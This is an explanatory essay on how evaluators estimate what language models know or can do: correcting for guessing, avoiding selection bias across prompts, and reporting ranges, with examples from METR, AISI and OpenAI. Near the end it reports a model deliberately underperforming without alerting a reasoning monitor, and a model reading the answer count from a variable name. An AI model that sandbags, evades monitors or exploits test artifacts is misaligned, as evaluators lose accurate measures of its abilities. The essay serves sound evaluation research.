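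Giving a model answer options or the first token of the answer reveals part of the answer. When given options, Lin and colleagues' models usually chose the correct names, which they could almost never produce without options, but did no better than chance on other facts that they could produce. An evaluation should therefore still count a correct answer to an open question when the model fails the same question with options. Supplying the first token corrected 40–50% of errors in most of the models that Sok and colleagues tested, though their crossed-cue test showed only a modest preference for right tokens over wrong ones.

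Patching needs the strictest control because any disturbance may change a wrong answer. Shi's gains from inserting the right entity are convincing because inserting a wrong entity did not produce them. Biran and colleagues had no such control for the answers they corrected by back-patching.

Fine-tuning can fail even when the model has every fact it needs. Balesni and colleagues found that practice on some two-hop questions did not carry over to others. Success is easier to interpret if the training items contain none of the tested facts, because the improvement then comes from either better access to those facts or better guessing. Questions about facts the model hasn't learned can help distinguish the two, since better access can't improve those answers.

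The evaluator should apply every step to a sample of correctly answered items too, and should rerun the original prompt unchanged, since some answers will change between runs anyway. METR also suggests trying the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Evaluators know this model has the ability, so they can check whether their methods reveal it.

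### Why one success is not enough

Each additional step gives the model another chance to be right by luck. Consider a question with four options about which the model knows nothing. A single guess is right 25% of the time. If the evaluator tries four prompts and the model guesses independently each time, the chance of at least one right answer is

1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68

If an evaluation counts a fact as known when the model answers correctly on at least one prompt, a model that guesses independently among four options has an 87% chance of getting credit for a fact after seven prompts. A habit can inflate the score even more than luck. If the evaluator shows the options in each of their four rotations and the model always answers A, the right answer will be at A in exactly one rotation, so the model would appear to know every fact in the test.

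The error lies in the order of two operations. Let s(i, e) be 1 if the model answers item i correctly under condition e, and 0 if not. Then

score under the best condition = max over e of [average over i of s(i, e)]

score counting any success = average over i of [max over e of s(i, e)]

The second can never be lower than the first, because it uses the best prompt for each question. Choosing that prompt requires the answers, since the evaluator must first see which prompt worked.

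Choosing one condition for the whole test reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose eight prompt formats all have a true accuracy of 50%, and the evaluator tries each on 100 items. Each score has a standard error of five points, and the best of eight independent scores would average about 57%. Choosing the format on one set of items and reporting its score on another removes this bias.

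The next remedy is to subtract the guessing rate. If a model knows a share k of the answers and picks evenly among m options for the rest, its score is s = k + (1 − k)/m, and therefore

k = (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

A score of 70% on four-option questions corresponds to k = 60%. The formula corrects too little for guessing if the model can rule out one or two options, and too much if a wrong option is especially tempting.

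A test can also make guessing unlikely to succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes a virology test by the nonprofit SecureBio in which each question has four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Tossing a coin for each statement would earn credit once in 16 attempts with four statements and about once in 1,000 with ten. The drawback is that a model that judges nine of ten statements correctly gets no credit.

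Evaluators can also require repeated success. With four options, four independent guesses are all correct only 0.4% of the time, and more than half of eight are correct 2.7% of the time. Calderon and colleagues shuffled the options in their multiple-choice questions so that each position held the right answer exactly twice in eight attempts. A model that always answers A therefore gets two of eight right and fails.

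Repeating a question does not detect a model that guesses the same answer every time, wherever that answer appears among the options. If its guesses are unrelated to the truth, the model still passes about a quarter of four-option questions, however often the evaluator repeats them. Requiring four correct answers in a row can also miss knowledge that the model recalls unreliably, since a model that answers correctly 80% of the time gets four in a row right only 41% of the time.

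### A 1,000-item test from raw score to range

A hypothetical test has 1,000 four-option questions. When the model answers immediately, it can reach the answer to 400 of them. With thinking, it can reach another 200. When it cannot reach the answer, it picks one of the four options at random. The evaluator knows none of this about the model and has to estimate it.

By default, the model answers 400 questions from knowledge and guesses 150 of the other 600 correctly, for a raw score of 55%. The evaluator then tries three more conditions: a reworded prompt, a repeated prompt and thinking. Only thinking helps the model reach more of the answers it knows, bringing the total to 600. An evaluator who counts a success in any of the four conditions credits the model with those 600 answers and with 68% of the other 400, which it guesses correctly at least once. That makes 873 answers, an estimate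 of 87%, although the model can reach only 60%.

A better procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside 200 questions at random and try all four conditions on them. Thinking scores about 70% and the others about 55%, so the evaluator selects thinking.
2. Run the default and thinking conditions on the other 800 questions. The expected scores are 440 and 560, or 55% and 70%.
3. Subtract the guessing rate, which gives 40% by default and 60% with thinking.
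4. Add the sampling error. A 95% interval runs from about 35% to 45% for the default condition and from about 56% to 64% for thinking.
5. Ask each of the 800 questions four times with thinking on and the options shuffled, and count those the model always gets right.

If the model either knew an answer perfectly or guessed, about 481 questions would pass the last step. Real models also get some questions right often but not always, so suppose only 440 pass, or 55%. One mixture that fits both this result and the 70% raw score is 400 questions the model always gets right, 120 it gets right three times in four, and 280 it guesses.

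The evaluator can then report that the model knows about 40% of the answers when it responds immediately and 55–60% with thinking. The low end of that range counts only answers the model gives every time. Each figure has a sampling error of three to five percentage points. The evaluator should also name the conditions and explain how they were chosen.

Retesting only the failures overstates the gain from thinking. Under the original assumptions, the model misses 360 of the 800 questions by default. Thinking corrects 180 of these, 60 of them through lucky guesses, but it also makes the model miss 60 questions that it had guessed correctly before. An evaluator who retests only the failures would count a gain of 180, when the true gain is 120.

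This test cannot distinguish whether the model lacks the remaining 40% of the facts or cannot reach them. To find out, the evaluator could place a sample of the questions about those facts after their source passages, with unlearned facts as a control.

### Matching the figure to the decision

Someone deciding whether to rely on a model needs its accuracy under the settings ordinary users have, because a score from the best prompt and unlimited thinking would be too optimistic. In a test for dangerous abilities, a score from the default settings would make the model look safer than it is. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because most usage happens there, and its tests of dangerous capabilities at the highest.

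For dangerous capabilities, an evaluation should estimate what the model can do under the best elicitation a realistic attacker could manage. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes malicious actors by their skill with elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the subject, and their computing resources. Separate estimates for a novice and a well-funded team would therefore be more useful than a single maximum.

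Knowledge of the subject matters partly because it lets people judge a model's output, and an evaluation should count any success among several attempts only if the user can recognize it. An attacker who runs an exploit can see whether it worked and discard the failures, so the right measure is the chance of at least one success in several attempts. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post on good practice, recommends allowing many attempts when a real attacker would have them. But someone who gets four different answers to a factual question and cannot check them gains little if one is right.

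The share of tasks a model solves at least once can be much higher than its average success rate. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long offensive security tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved nine at least once but had an average success rate of 59%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The share solved at least once is more relevant to a defender who expects a persistent attacker, while the average is more relevant to a company that wants to leave such work to the model.

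A developer deciding how to improve a model needs to know why it fails. Calderon and colleagues argue that missing facts call for more training data or a larger model, while recall failures call for changes to later training or more thinking. By their count, recall failures made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors. A developer who looked only at the error rate might pay to store facts the model already holds.

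### What evaluators do now

METR's 2024 guidelines separate the choice of methods from the final score. Evaluators improve the model's performance on a development set of tasks and then measure it on a separate test set. They sort the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. Examples are refusals and a bug that cuts off the instructions. Evaluators repair these even during the final test, or count the run as a success.
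- Tradeoffs have an easy fix that may cause harm on other tasks. Evaluators can treat them as spurious, or try to fix them on the development set and accept whatever remains.
- "Real" failures have no obvious fix. Evaluators try to reduce them on the development set and leave them in the final score.

METR described these recommendations as reasoned guesses because it had not tested whether failures fall into such groups. It also listed warning signs, such as a much higher score on the development set than on the test set, which may mean the evaluators fitted their methods to particular tasks.

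According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR currently uses a small development set to choose a scaffold, the program that gives a model tools and runs it step by step. It then runs each test task six times. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An average near 50% does not show this pattern. GPT-5 was unreliable on the mixed third. On the third it always failed, it may lack the ability, or the scaffold may not have brought it out.

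Evidence about how much elicitation adds is mixed. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general scaffolds with products that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models, and found that the products did not significantly increase the length of task that models could complete. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's more complex scaffold in 14.5% of samples with GPT-5. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the estimated task length.

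These findings are compatible because METR compared the products with scaffolds that already worked well. The first tools and a sensible prompt may help a lot, and further refinement may help much less. METR also had to rescore some runs because its scoring code had rejected correct answers with extra spaces or line breaks.

AISI's protocol includes a baseline, a pilot study and protection against test items leaking into the material used to develop prompts. Researchers also report negative results, which helps others judge whether a successful method was one of two the team tried or one of fifty. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, also at AISI, favour adding open-ended questions to multiple-choice tests. They say this gives a much more complete picture of what a model can do, although the answers are harder to grade.

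OpenAI tests GPT-5.6 at maximum effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities", but later calls the results a lower bound, because other prompts, scaffolds or fine-tuning could bring out more. "Lower bound" is the better description, since a finite set of trials can show that a model is able to do something, but cannot rule out that another method would have worked where these failed.

A test score is a lower bound on a capability only if the test measures that capability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where a model has to exploit known flaws in a browser component. In one task it could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore thinks exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated the score.

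Another Astra result may be too low. Each question in a protein test listed five candidates. Exactly one binds to the target, but the model wasn't told how many do. Astra scored 0.0%, although picking one candidate at random would presumably be right about 20% of the time. A score so far below chance suggests that the way the model answered, such as naming several candidates, affected the result. OpenAI has retired the test, partly because some earlier versions of the model had worked out the number of binders from a variable's name.

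Refusals also make latent capability harder to estimate. SecureBio reported that Astra scored 57.8% on its virology test after excluding the questions the model refused. Excluding them is fair if the model would have done as well on those questions as on the rest. Suppose it refused 20 of 100 questions and answered 46 correctly. The corrected score is 57.5%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 46% to 66%, depending on how many of the refused questions it could have answered correctly. Evaluators can avoid the problem by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not have the usual training to refuse. OpenAI did this for several tests.

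A model might also fail on purpose. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's account of a check for this, in which a model graded 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities for refusals and deliberate underperformance. But when OpenAI told Astra to underperform, Astra could do so without alerting a monitor that read its reasoning. None of the seven steps in the table was designed to detect deliberate failure, though fine-tuning might overcome it.

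Of these approaches, only Calderon and colleagues' separates missing knowledge from failed access. METR sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them, not by cause, so its list of "real" failures includes both a lack of domain knowledge and difficulty using information from earlier in the prompt. If repeating the prompt fixes a failure, METR's scheme might class it as spurious, or as a tradeoff because repetition lowers some models' scores on other tests. The scores in OpenAI's system cards show how often a model succeeded or refused, but do not divide its wrong answers by cause.

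Running a leading model through all of WikiProfile costs about $500, and less without the multiple-choice questions. The larger obstacle is that the benchmark covers single facts from Wikipedia, while tests for dangerous capabilities involve long tasks and specialist knowledge. Calderon and colleagues suggest that their method for writing questions may work with other collections of text. An evaluator could try it on virology papers, using the passages to test what a model has stored and separate questions to test what it can recall.

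The result could change how reassuring a low score is. If a model fails because its developer kept certain facts out of the training data, it will probably keep failing until someone supplies them. If it has stored the facts but cannot reach them, a better prompt, more thinking or a short round of fine-tuning might be enough for it to succeed.
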